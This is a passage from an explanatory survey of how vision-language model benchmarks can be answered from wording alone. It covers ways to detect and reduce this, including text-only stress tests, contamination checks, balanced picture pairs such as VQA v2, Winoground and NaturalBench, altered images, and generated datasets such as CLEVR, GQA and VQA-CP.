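In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the self-driving company Zoox looked for similar clues in questions they had generated themselves. Each question asked what a particular road user did, such as turning or changing lanes, in a ten-second clip of traffic seen from above. Gemini 2.5 turned a label for the correct maneuver into a sentence and then wrote three wrong answers.

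The team read a sample of the questions to make sure there were no obvious giveaways. An ordinary blind test was also fairly reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1% without the video, about 13 points above chance, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 29.6%. Then Kulgod and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions of this kind. With the video blanked out, it scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance. (This figure leaves out questions with the option that the road user is not visible, which is a sensible answer to a blank video.)

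The remedy resembles one that Chao and colleagues proposed in 2017. The team took each clip's distractors from the correct answers to other clips that showed a different maneuver. Gemini had therefore written every option as the correct answer for some clip, so style no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After training on the new questions, the small model's blind score was 27.9%, 2.9 points above chance. It could still learn the task with the video, scoring 75.7%, or 88.1% when the team also trained the part that processes images.

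Kulgod and colleagues tested this on one task and trained only one model. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the maneuvers come from a fixed list and are about equally common. Borrowed answers would be harder to find for questions on many different subjects.

### Spotting unanswerable questions from the text

Wording can even reveal whether a question has an answer. Some benchmarks include questions that cannot be answered from their pictures, to test whether a model will decline to answer. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) gave a vision-language model only the text of questions from such benchmarks, then trained a small network on the model's internal representations to predict which questions were answerable. The network was right 90.2% of the time on MM-UPD, 68.7% on TUBench, and only 54.0% on UNK-VQA.

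A second network, given the picture but not the question, was right more than 99% of the time on one part of TUBench. The designers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, so a model could learn to decline whenever a table has an empty cell, whatever the question.

For their own benchmark, VAD-R, He and Chen used unedited photographs and discarded questions that a text-only network could classify as answerable or unanswerable. This filter and a later check of each unanswerable question against its picture cut 30,386 candidates to 1,852, half of them unanswerable. The text-only network then scored 48.2%, about the same as guessing. The low score is partly a result of the filtering, because the filter and the final test used the same vision-language model, and a different model might still detect clues in the questions.

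The question format also affects how models handle unanswerable questions. When He and Chen simply asked eight open models the VAD-R questions, the models declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether each question was answerable, the same models recognized 78.0% of the unanswerable ones. A benchmark that lists "unanswerable" among its options may therefore make models look much more cautious than they are in ordinary use.

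### Pruning VSI-Bench

Better distractors can't fix a numerical question whose answer is predictable. Brown and colleagues tried removing such questions from VSI-Bench. They wrote a separate filter for each type of question, using statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%).

On the reduced set of questions, the LLaVA-Video-7B model that had been trained on 10,000 similar questions scored 32.0% without the video, down from 44.7%. Its score with the video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%, so the gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the change came from which questions were removed, not how many.

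The gap also widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning about video. For the other five models, it changed by about two points at most. These models started with lower blind scores, so they had probably learned less of what the filters removed.

Some of the fall in the blind score follows directly from the pruning method. If a designer removes questions about objects of typical size, a model that guesses typical sizes will do badly on the rest. A model trained on the remaining questions might learn to guess atypical sizes instead. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns and that they didn't repeat the stress test afterwards. Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Because of this change in coverage, they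 released the pruned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, as a separate benchmark.

An automatic procedure was partly successful. It removes the most guessable questions in batches and retrains the detector after each batch, because every removal changes which of the remaining answers are predictable. Applied within each question type at the same 54% rate, it widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The choice of detector strongly affects which questions are removed. The language model flagged 200 questions and the random forest flagged 1,000, but only 68 were flagged by both. On MMMU, where the stress test had found few learnable patterns, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random.

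### Detecting contamination

A model that has seen the test questions in training has all the information that the stress test gives its text-only model, and it may also have memorized the answer to the exact question it is asked. This problem, called contamination, seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an audit of 20 benchmarks in which some base models (models with only general pretraining) reproduced complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. Without credit for the leaked examples, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed.

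Developers can search their training data for test questions, but a match on the image or the text alone is weak evidence of a leak. As *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) explains, many datasets legitimately reuse the same image with different questions. Similarly, a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated charts. Developers should therefore remove a training example only if both its image and its text match a test example.

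Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they have to test the model itself for memorization. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many academic subjects, researchers gave three leading models the picture and the first 35% of each long question and asked them to complete the question. The researchers found no strong evidence of memorization, even when they supplied the name and year of the exam. But this test could miss a model that has memorized an answer and cannot reproduce the question.

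In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods on two open models that they had deliberately trained on test questions. A rise in the blind score was an unreliable sign of contamination. After three training passes through MMStar, one version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B improved from 37.8% to 50.7% with the pictures, but its blind score fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. Perhaps the model had learned to associate the answers with the pictures and could not produce them from the text alone.

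Park and colleagues detected contamination more reliably with altered pictures. An image generator changes the detail that decides the answer, for example by turning a speed limit of 35 into 45, and leaves the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. The uncontaminated LLaVA scored 69.3% on the altered questions, which are easier than the originals. The contaminated version scored 37.0%, down from 50.7% on the originals. Treating any drop from the original to the altered questions as a sign of contamination caught every contaminated version of both models on MMStar.

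That is an easy case for detecting contamination, though, because the models had trained directly on the whole benchmark. Contamination would be harder to detect if only a few test questions appeared in a huge pretraining collection. And since the altered questions are easier, a lightly contaminated model's score might not drop at all.

### What private test sets solve and cost

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep the test questions secret, since a model cannot memorize questions that are not in its training data. ReXVQA reserves a private set of 41,007 questions for scoring models on a leaderboard. But a model can still learn how the same authors, or the same question-writing program, tend to phrase a correct answer. Asadi and colleagues tested their text-only model on ReXVQA's public and private questions, and the patterns it had learned from the public training set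 worked on both.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Luo and colleagues found the wrong reference answers in GQA only because they could read the questions. In an early review of 120 ReXVQA questions, the makers' experts found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer. The makers then revised their method, but nobody outside the team can check the private set this way.

A private test set may not stay private, because testing a commercial model usually requires the organizers to send the questions to the company that runs it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs that AI agents already recall hidden tests.

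Asadi and colleagues recommend either keeping benchmarks private or continually updating them. *MMBench-Live* (2026) takes the second approach. Renewing the questions gives them less time to leak, but someone has to keep writing and checking new ones. Scores from different dates also come from different questions, so a fair comparison requires running the older models again.

Both approaches still require checking for statistical shortcuts, and only the organizers can do this with a private set. They could run the stress test on the private questions and publish the gain next to the leaderboard. For a benchmark the size of VSI-Bench, this would take less than an hour of computing.

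## Keeping the question and changing the picture

A designer can also stop the wording from giving away the answer by asking the same question about two similar pictures with different correct answers. The question and its two pictures are called a balanced pair. If one photograph shows a man standing and the other shows a man sitting, a model has to use the photographs to answer "Is the man standing?" correctly both times.

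### Why equal numbers of "yes" and "no" are not enough

A benchmark with as many "yes" answers as "no" answers can still be easy to guess, because a model can learn which answer goes with which wording. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the VQA dataset, "yes" is correct for 98% of questions that start with "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those that start with "Is the man standing". This is partly because the question writers were looking at the picture, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless they can see one.

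The important quantity is how uncertain the answer remains once the question is known. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For answers *A* and questions *Q*, the two entropies are

H(*A*) = −∑ₐ P(*a*) log₂ P(*a*)

H(*A* | *Q*) = ∑_q P(*q*) H(*A* | *Q* = *q*)

Suppose a benchmark has only two questions, asked equally often, and the answer is always "yes" to one and always "no" to the other. Overall, half the answers are "yes", so H(*A*) is 1 bit. But H(*A* | *Q*) is 0, and a model that has learned the two answers scores 100% without seeing any pictures. If each question instead comes with one "yes" picture and one "no" picture, H(*A* | *Q*) rises to 1 bit.

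### What a model can score without seeing the pair

A model that gives the same answer to a question, whatever the picture, gets at most one of the two pictures right. It therefore scores at most 50% if each answer is marked separately, and 0 if it must get both right to earn a mark.

When a yes/no question has opposite answers for two pictures, a model that guesses "yes" with probability *p* each time averages 50% on single questions but gets both pictures right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This pair score is highest, at 25%, when *p* is 1/2, and it is zero when the model always gives the same answer.

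The pair score also depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed across pairs. A model that scores *s* on single questions can have a pair score anywhere from 2*s* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to *s*. If it scores 80%, for example, its pair score is between 60% and 80%. The pair score is lowest when the model gets one picture right in every pair it fails, as it would if it gave the same answer to both pictures.

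### Editing clip-art scenes

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, made balanced pairs from the editable clip-art scenes in the VQA dataset. Workers saw a scene with a yes/no question and changed the scene as little as possible to flip the answer. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", they could drag the sun into open sky. The question still had to make sense, so they could not change the answer to "Is the woman sitting on the couch?" by deleting the woman.

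The team then trained three networks, first on the original scenes and then on a set that included the edited ones. One network received only the question, one also received a summary of the whole scene, and one processed the objects named in the question.

| Training data and network | Original test (%) | Balanced test (%) | Both scenes right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes: question only | 78.90 | 65.98 | 0 |
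| Original scenes: whole scene | 78.49 | 65.89 | 3.20 |
| Original scenes: named objects | 79.20 | 68.08 | 9.84 |
| Balanced scenes: question only | 60.80 | 63.33 | 0 |
| Balanced scenes: whole scene | 69.19 | 71.03 | 23.13 |
| Balanced scenes: named objects | 72.80 | 74.65 | 34.73 |

After training on the original scenes, all three networks scored within a point of each other on the original test, although one of them was given no scenes as input. The pair scores show that the other two made little use of the scenes.

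The question-only network scored above 50% on the balanced test for two reasons. The VQA scoring rule gives credit for minority answers, and about a fifth of the scenes had no partner with the opposite answer. Workers could not edit about 6% of the test scenes, for example because the clip-art library had no rain. In about another 15%, the most common answer from ten new workers was not the one the editor intended. The pair scores exclude these cases.

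The best pair score, 34.73%, is only about 10 points above chance (25%), and the whole-scene network scored slightly below chance. Without the scene, these networks would give the same answer twice and score 0, so any correct pair means that the scene affected the answer. But a network whose answers changed with the scene in ways unrelated to the question could still get about a quarter of the pairs right.

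### Pairing photographs in VQA v2

Photographs were not this easy to edit in 2016, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second photograph that changed the answer. For each question in the VQA dataset, a worker saw the original answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original photograph, as measured by a neural network. The worker picked one where the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, added about 479,000 picture-question combinations to the original 614,000.

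The table shows how several models did on the old and new data. MCB won the 2016 VQA competition. HieCoAtt is a network that learns which parts of the picture and the question to emphasise.

| Score (%) | Trained and tested on old data | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on the same amount of new data | Trained on all the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
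| Language-only network | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |

MCB scored 6.1 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and 10.8 points lower on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models had been exploiting language priors. But the new test is also harder visually, because the two photographs in a pair look alike. That difficulty can't affect the language-only network, which doesn't use the pictures. Its score still fell by 6.8 points, so the loss of language priors is large enough to explain MCB's whole drop.

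Training on pairs increased the models' use of the pictures. With the same amount of training data, MCB gained 1.9 points on the new test, while the language-only network gained almost nothing. With all the new data, MCB led the language-only network by 16.1 points, compared with 12.2 on the old dataset.

Scores on pairs were much lower than scores on single questions. HieCoAtt, trained on the old data, scored 50.31% on single questions but answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs. It gave the same answer for both photographs in 59.9% of pairs. After training on balanced data, it got 17.7% of pairs right and repeated its answer in 49.4%.

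VQA v2 is only partly balanced. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was so small in the original that the similar photographs did not contain it. Other times the alternative answer was too rare, as with a banana that isn't yellow or a woman who is flying. For about 9% of the questions, the new photograph had the same most common answer as the old one.

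The questions without a partner stayed in the dataset, and they include some of the easiest to guess. They probably help explain why the language-only network still scored 43.01%. Pairing photographs works well when both answers are common in the world, but it can't do much about knowledge shortcuts such as guessing that bananas are yellow.

### Winoground

A model can also fail by matching words to objects without understanding how the words fit together. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests for this with two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. For example, if one caption is "the tree is in the shopping cart", the other is "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four experts put together 400 of these sets by hand.

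A model rates how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four ratings per group. Winoground turns them into three scores:

- **Text score:** for each picture, the right caption gets the higher rating.
- **Image score:** for each caption, the right picture gets the higher rating.
- **Group score:** all of these comparisons are correct.

For random ratings, the text and image scores are each 25%, because each requires two independent comparisons to be correct. The group score is 16.67%, because the two correct combinations must have the two highest ratings, and there are six equally likely ways to choose the top two out of four.

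At launch, every model had a lower group score than random ratings would get. VinVL did best, with 14.50%, and CLIP, a widely used model for matching pictures with text, scored 8.00%. People scored 85.50%. A model can do worse than random ratings if it rates the same caption higher for both pictures, or the same picture higher for both captions.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) gives the previous best as 58.75%, from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting, and reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

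### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to visual questions. Each group has two photographs and two questions. Changing either the photograph or the question changes the answer, so neither alone determines it.

The researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP and a similar model had mixed up. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions that should have opposite answers for the two photographs, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" Two people checked each answer against its photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The main English set has 7,600 combinations of photograph and question, in 1,900 groups of four.

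The first results appeared in 2024, and a later version added o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Score (%) | Single answers | One question, both pictures | One picture, both questions | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
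| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The gap between people and o3 is about 11 points on single answers and 37 points on whole groups. It widens partly because of the scoring rule, since requiring four correct answers lowers a weaker score more. With 86.1% accuracy on each of four unrelated questions, a model would get all four right only about 55% of the time, which is almost exactly o3's group score.

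The design blocks text-only shortcuts. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions and answers without the pictures, much as Brown and colleagues later did in their stress test. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the other half. The same training on six older benchmarks produced scores well above chance, sometimes as high as those of a vision-language model trained with the pictures.

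### Does group scoring understate what models can do?

Zhu and colleagues argue that Winoground's group score is too strict because it checks each comparison separately, so a model can fail a group even when its ratings favor the correct pairing overall. They propose a matching score, which asks only whether the correct way of pairing the pictures and captions has a higher total rating than the wrong way. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the rating for picture *i* with caption *j*, the condition is

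*s*₁₁ + *s*₂₂ > *s*₁₂ + *s*₂₁

Suppose a model scores the first picture 0.9 with its own caption and 0.7 with the other, and the second picture 0.5 with its own caption and 0.6 with the other. It fails the group score because it scores the wrong caption higher for the second picture. But it passes the matching score because the correct pairing totals 1.4 and the wrong one 1.3.

GPT-4.1 scored 91.38% on Winoground by matching, up from 69.75% by group score. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the first result to exceed the human score of 85.50%. The score of a smaller model, SigLIP-B16, rose from 10.25% to 67.00%.

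However, two pictures and two captions can be paired in only two ways, so a random guess is right half the time by matching, compared with a sixth of the time by group score. After correcting each score for guessing, GPT-4.1 gets 64% by group score and 83% by matching, while people get 83% by group score. GPT-4.1's lead over people disappears, but most of its improvement remains. SigLIP-B16 still gets 34% by matching after the correction, so it has some real ability that its below-chance group score did not show.

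The comparison with people is also uneven. The human score came from workers who saw one picture and one caption at a time and said whether the two matched. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would do much better if they saw both pictures and both captions together. Matching gives the model that advantage, because it relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two pictures.

*NaturalBench* reports a similar result for visual questions. It adjusted how readily a model says "yes" separately for each group, so that two of the four combinations got one answer and two got the other. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6% (the starting score differs slightly from the one in the table because the answers were read from the model's probabilities). Random ratings would score about 17% under this rule, so chance explains only a small part of the rise. GPT-4o often rated "yes"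 as more likely for the right picture, but still said "yes" to both.

The strict score is a better guide to how reliable the model will be in use, because someone who asks about a single photograph can't tell the model that another photograph has the opposite answer. A matching score is better for finding out whether the model can detect the difference between the pictures at all. A comparison of models with people should use the same scoring rule for both.

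### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

Image generators and editing programs can now supply the pictures that VQA v2's workers could not find. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar things and asked simple questions about them. They gave chickens a third leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. People checked the generated pictures and rejected any that were poor or debatable.

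Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a sample of the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average score was 17.05%, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 20.25%. When an animal had an extra leg, the models counted the legs correctly for only 1.01% of birds and 2.50% of mammals.

Across all the altered pictures, 75.70% of the answers were the wrong answers Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as two legs for a chicken. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that the surroundings had encouraged the usual answer. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

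The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", didn't suggest an answer. Earlier tests had often put the false expectation into the question, for example by asking whether the mouse is smaller than the cat when the picture shows a giant mouse. A wrong answer to that kind of question might come from its leading wording.

Editing a picture risks making it unclear, since a badly drawn extra leg may be hard for anyone to count. *CounterCount* (2026), a newer test that uses pictures with an unusual number of ears or wheels, criticises another benchmark for including ambiguous images.

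### Hiding the part that matters

Instead of changing the answer, a researcher can hide the part of the picture that the question is about and see whether the model reacts. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six open models and three benchmarks. A program located the object named in the question and blurred it. Zhang then compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word before and after the blur, using

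change = ∑ₐ P(*a*) log [P(*a*) / P′(*a*)]

where P is the probability with the clear picture and P′ is the probability with the blurred one. The result is 0 if nothing changes. Zhang counted a model as insensitive to the blur if the change was below 0.05. For a yes/no question, that would allow the probability of "yes" to fall from 90% to about 78%.

Between 40% and 97% of the samples fell below this threshold, depending on the model and benchmark. Blurring the whole picture had a much larger effect. For one model, it left only 6% of the samples below the threshold, compared with 41.5% when the blur covered just the relevant region. The models were using the pictures, but often not the part the question was about.

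Zhang also checked whether the blur was too weak for the models to detect, using 83 samples where one model had barely reacted. A simple classifier used the output of each model's vision encoder, the part that processes the picture, and correctly labelled pictures as blurred or clear 72 to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models' top answer changed in only 2 to 11% of these samples. Zhang concludes that the information reaches the encoder but doesn't affect the answer.

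The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A model can detect that a dog is blurred and still recognise it as a dog, in which case its answer should stay the same. The rest of the picture may also be enough to answer the question. The highest figures mostly come from HallusionBench, which contains charts and diagrams where blurring one region is less informative.

Insensitive answers were still usually correct. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, the model Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of samples in the fifth where it was least sensitive, and on none in the fifth where it was most sensitive. The pattern reversed on another benchmark, MMVP, where the error rates were 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive.

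Replacing the object gives clearer evidence because it changes the correct answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took POPE questions about objects that were present and altered the photographs in three ways. Seven open models said "yes" 93 to 99% of the time with the original photographs, and still did so 67 to 94% of the time when the object was blacked out along its outline. The models may have recognized the object from that outline. When a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings, they said "yes" 44 to 84% of the time.

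In the third version, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer became "no". The six models tested still said "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases. A few of these answers could be right if the photograph contained a second object of the same kind. But the results suggest that the models often inferred the object from the scene, such as a baseball glove from a baseball game. A blind test would miss this shortcut because it depends on the picture.

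### Shortcut or poor eyesight?

A model that gives the same answer to two different pictures may be relying on a shortcut, unable to tell the pictures apart, or both. In some Winoground groups, both photographs come from the same series, with the same people and background, and most of the models first tested on the benchmark got none of these groups right. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the models' visual encoders were too weak to tell the photographs apart, so the models fell back on whichever caption or picture they were already biased toward.

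The language of the captions can also be a problem. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground's examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual or nearly ungrammatical text. People also struggle with some captions. In one group, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, although the experts thought it fitted one better.

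Altered pictures leave the same doubt. The perfect scores on ordinary chickens don't prove that the models can count legs, because the models could have recognised the chicken and recalled the number. A model that overlooks a small extra leg will give the same usual answer as a model that doesn't count.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they showed the model other pictures with correct answers, such as a five-legged dog. A few examples are unlikely to improve a model's perception, so if the model answers correctly after seeing them, it could probably already detect the extra leg.

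With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. It gained more on altered pictures in all five areas tested: counting, colors, shapes, directions and positions. Many of its original errors therefore came from expectations that overrode what it could see. The examples also indicated that the pictures might be odd, which a user wouldn't normally do, so the higher score doesn't predict how the model will answer without examples.

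The method helped less when the visual task was difficult. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. Wang and colleagues also asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task with no usual number to recall. Examples did not reliably help, and for some counts, such as 10 and 15, they made the models less accurate.

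## Generated scenes and shifted answers

Balanced pairs take a lot of human work, and some questions remain unpaired. Generating the pictures with a program avoids both problems. The program records every object in the scene, so it can calculate the answer to any question about those objects. It can also keep generating questions until no answer is much more common than the others.

### How CLEVR makes a question

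*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a benchmark of 100,000 generated pictures and about a million questions. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

Each picture in CLEVR shows three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colors, which makes 96 kinds. The program chooses objects and positions at random, records them in a scene graph (a list of the objects, their properties and their spatial relations), and renders the picture from that. Any shape can have any color, so a model can't use common sense to guess an object's color, as it could guess that a banana is yellow.

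Every question is also a small program that runs on the scene graph. Take "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" and a scene with a small brown cube in front, a gray cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back. The program works as follows:

1. Start with all three objects.
2. Keep the cylinders, which leaves one object.
3. Check that there is exactly one. If not, reject the question as ambiguous.
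4. Find everything behind that cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. Keep the cubes, and check again that there is exactly one.
6. Return its color, "brown".

The reference answer is therefore exact and needs no human labeling. The generator also rejects questions with unnecessary details. For example, if the scene had only one cube, it would reject a question that used a cylinder to identify that cube.

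This check doesn't remove every shortcut. Both cubes in the example are brown, so a model that ignores "behind the cylinder" still answers correctly. Johnson and colleagues measured how many steps each question needed by cutting steps from its program until the answer changed. The early models' error rates rose with that number, but not with the length of the full program.

The generator discards some questions so that the answers within each of 90 question families are about equally common. This worked well for colors, where a network given only the question scored close to 12.5%, the chance score for eight colors. It worked less well for questions about whether an object exists, where such a network scored about 60%, compared with 50% for chance. A "large red cube" is less likely to be in a scene than a "red cube", so longer descriptions probably go with the answer "no" more often.

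### Solved within six months

CLEVR looked hard at first. The best early network scored 68.5%, compared with 92.6% for people and 46.8% for a network that wasn't shown the picture. The best network identified an object's properties 85.3% of the time, but it scored 52.3%, about the same as guessing, on questions about whether two objects shared a property.

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, addressed that weakness directly. Their network examines every pair of regions in the picture:

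answer = *f*( ∑ᵢⱼ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ, *q*) )

Here *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are two regions, *q* is the question, and *f* and *g* are small networks. The same *g* handles every pair, so the full model has to learn only once how to compare two things. Six months after CLEVR's release, the model scored 95.5% on it overall and 97.1% on questions that compare properties.

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues had already reached 96.9% accuracy in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017). They trained one network to translate the question into a CLEVR program and another to carry out the steps. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) reported 99.8% by splitting the task in a similar way.

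These models suited CLEVR because their designers knew how CLEVR worked. In a test of how much the program-executing model's success depended on the template wording, crowd workers wrote their own questions about CLEVR pictures, and only questions that at least two of three other workers could answer were kept. A version of the model that scored 95.4% on CLEVR's own questions scored 54.0% on these, and 66.6% after extra training on questions written by people. Some of the new questions required skills that CLEVR doesn't teach, so the drop isn't all due to wording. Poor image recognition can't explain it, because the pictures were of the same kind.

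Designers who generate their data can score answers exactly and closely control what the answers are. But the pictures cover a narrow range, the wording comes from templates, and the generator adds its own regularities, as in VSI-Bench. Johnson and colleagues said from the start that a high CLEVR score was not a goal in itself and that researchers should use CLEVR alongside other datasets.

### Rearranging the scenes

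Near-perfect scores also don't show whether a model would answer correctly on every scene that CLEVR's rules allow. Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, trained an adversary program to move the objects until a model changed its answer. The adversary learns by trial and error from the model's answers, without access to the model's internal workings. After each move, the question's own program runs on the new scene graph to confirm that the correct answer is unchanged, and another check enforces CLEVR's limits on spacing and visibility.

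The adversary trained on sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 picture-question pairs, with thirty runs for each size. In the worst sets of 10 shown here, every model scored 100% before the objects moved.

| Score (%) | CLEVR | After moves, sets of 10 | After moves, sets of 1,000 | After moves, worst set of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 98.5 | 60 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 69 |
| Program-executing model | 96.9 | 84.3 | 94.1 | 48 |
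| Pair-comparing network (retrained) | 93.2 | 80.5 | 90.5 | 47 |
| Model given the scene graph | 96.8 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 77 |

The model in the last row received an exact description of the scene instead of a picture, and its score still fell. At least some failures therefore come from how a model uses information rather than from misreading the picture.

Mouselinos and colleagues doubt that such models reason without exploiting biases in the data, but the averages support a milder conclusion. The two best models still answered about 94% of the questions correctly when the adversary worked on ten pairs at a time, and about 98% when it worked on a thousand. They seem to fail on scattered scenes that a random sample would rarely include. Adding rearranged scenes to one model's training data made it only slightly more robust.

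### GQA: programs for real photographs

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies CLEVR's method to photographs. Hudson and Manning started from 113,018 photographs with human-written scene graphs, which list the objects, their properties and their relations. They cleaned up the vocabulary and generated about 22 million questions from 524 patterns, 274 of them derived from questions in the VQA dataset. The question "What color is the apple on the white table?" becomes a program that selects the table, checks that it is white, finds the apple on it, and returns the apple's color.

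Real photographs bring back knowledge shortcuts. Most tables are wooden, for example, so a model can often guess a table's material without looking at the image. Hudson and Manning reduced these shortcuts but did not try to eliminate them. Within each group of questions, such as those about the color of apples, they removed some of the questions with the most common answers but kept the answers in the same order of frequency. After this step and a further selection by question type, 1.7 million questions remained.

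People scored 89.3% on GQA, the best model scored 54.06%, and a network that wasn't shown the picture scored 41.07% overall. That network scored 61.90% on questions with two possible answers but only 22.69% on open ones.

Because the programs show which answers follow from others, GQA can also test whether a model contradicts itself. If a model correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a red apple to the left of the white plate?", it should also answer "yes" when asked whether the plate is to the right of the apple. For each question a model gets right, GQA measures its accuracy on the questions whose answers follow. The consistency score is the average of these accuracies. People scored 98.4% and the best model 81.59%.

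Shortcuts are less likely to produce high consistency than high accuracy, but the network without the picture still scored 68.68% on consistency, so this score also needs to be compared with a blind baseline. GQA also measures plausibility, which requires only that an answer make sense for the object, such as "red" or "green" for an apple. The network without the picture scored higher on plausibility (87.30%) than the best model (84.48%), which is unsurprising because a language prior provides plausible answers.

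Using photographs also makes scoring less exact. GQA's reference answers depend on human descriptions, which can be wrong or leave out a synonym, as a manual check by Luo and colleagues showed. The wording of the questions still comes mostly from templates. One model scored 52.1% on the VQA dataset after training on GQA, compared with 68.3% after training on the VQA dataset itself.

### Opposite answers in training and test

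Another way to control the data is to keep every picture and question as it is and change only which ones a model trains on. If tennis is the usual answer to "What sport...?" in both the training and the test questions, a model that has learned to answer "tennis" will do well. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore divided the existing datasets so that the usual answers in training differed from those in the test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

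"Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer" grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, so that "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". It then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set, while ensuring that nearly all the words in the test questions and answers also appeared in training. A model could still learn what black looks like, but not that "black" is a common answer to "What color is the...?"

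The table compares scores on VQA v2 with scores on the version of VQA-CP made from it. For each score, the model was trained on that dataset's own training set.

| Score (%) | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
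| NMN | 51.62 | 27.47 | 73.38 | 38.94 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The three models that used the pictures lost between 23 and 27 points. On yes/no questions, they scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. A model that merely interpreted pictures poorly would score near 50%, so what these models had learned about the usual answers must often have outweighed the picture.

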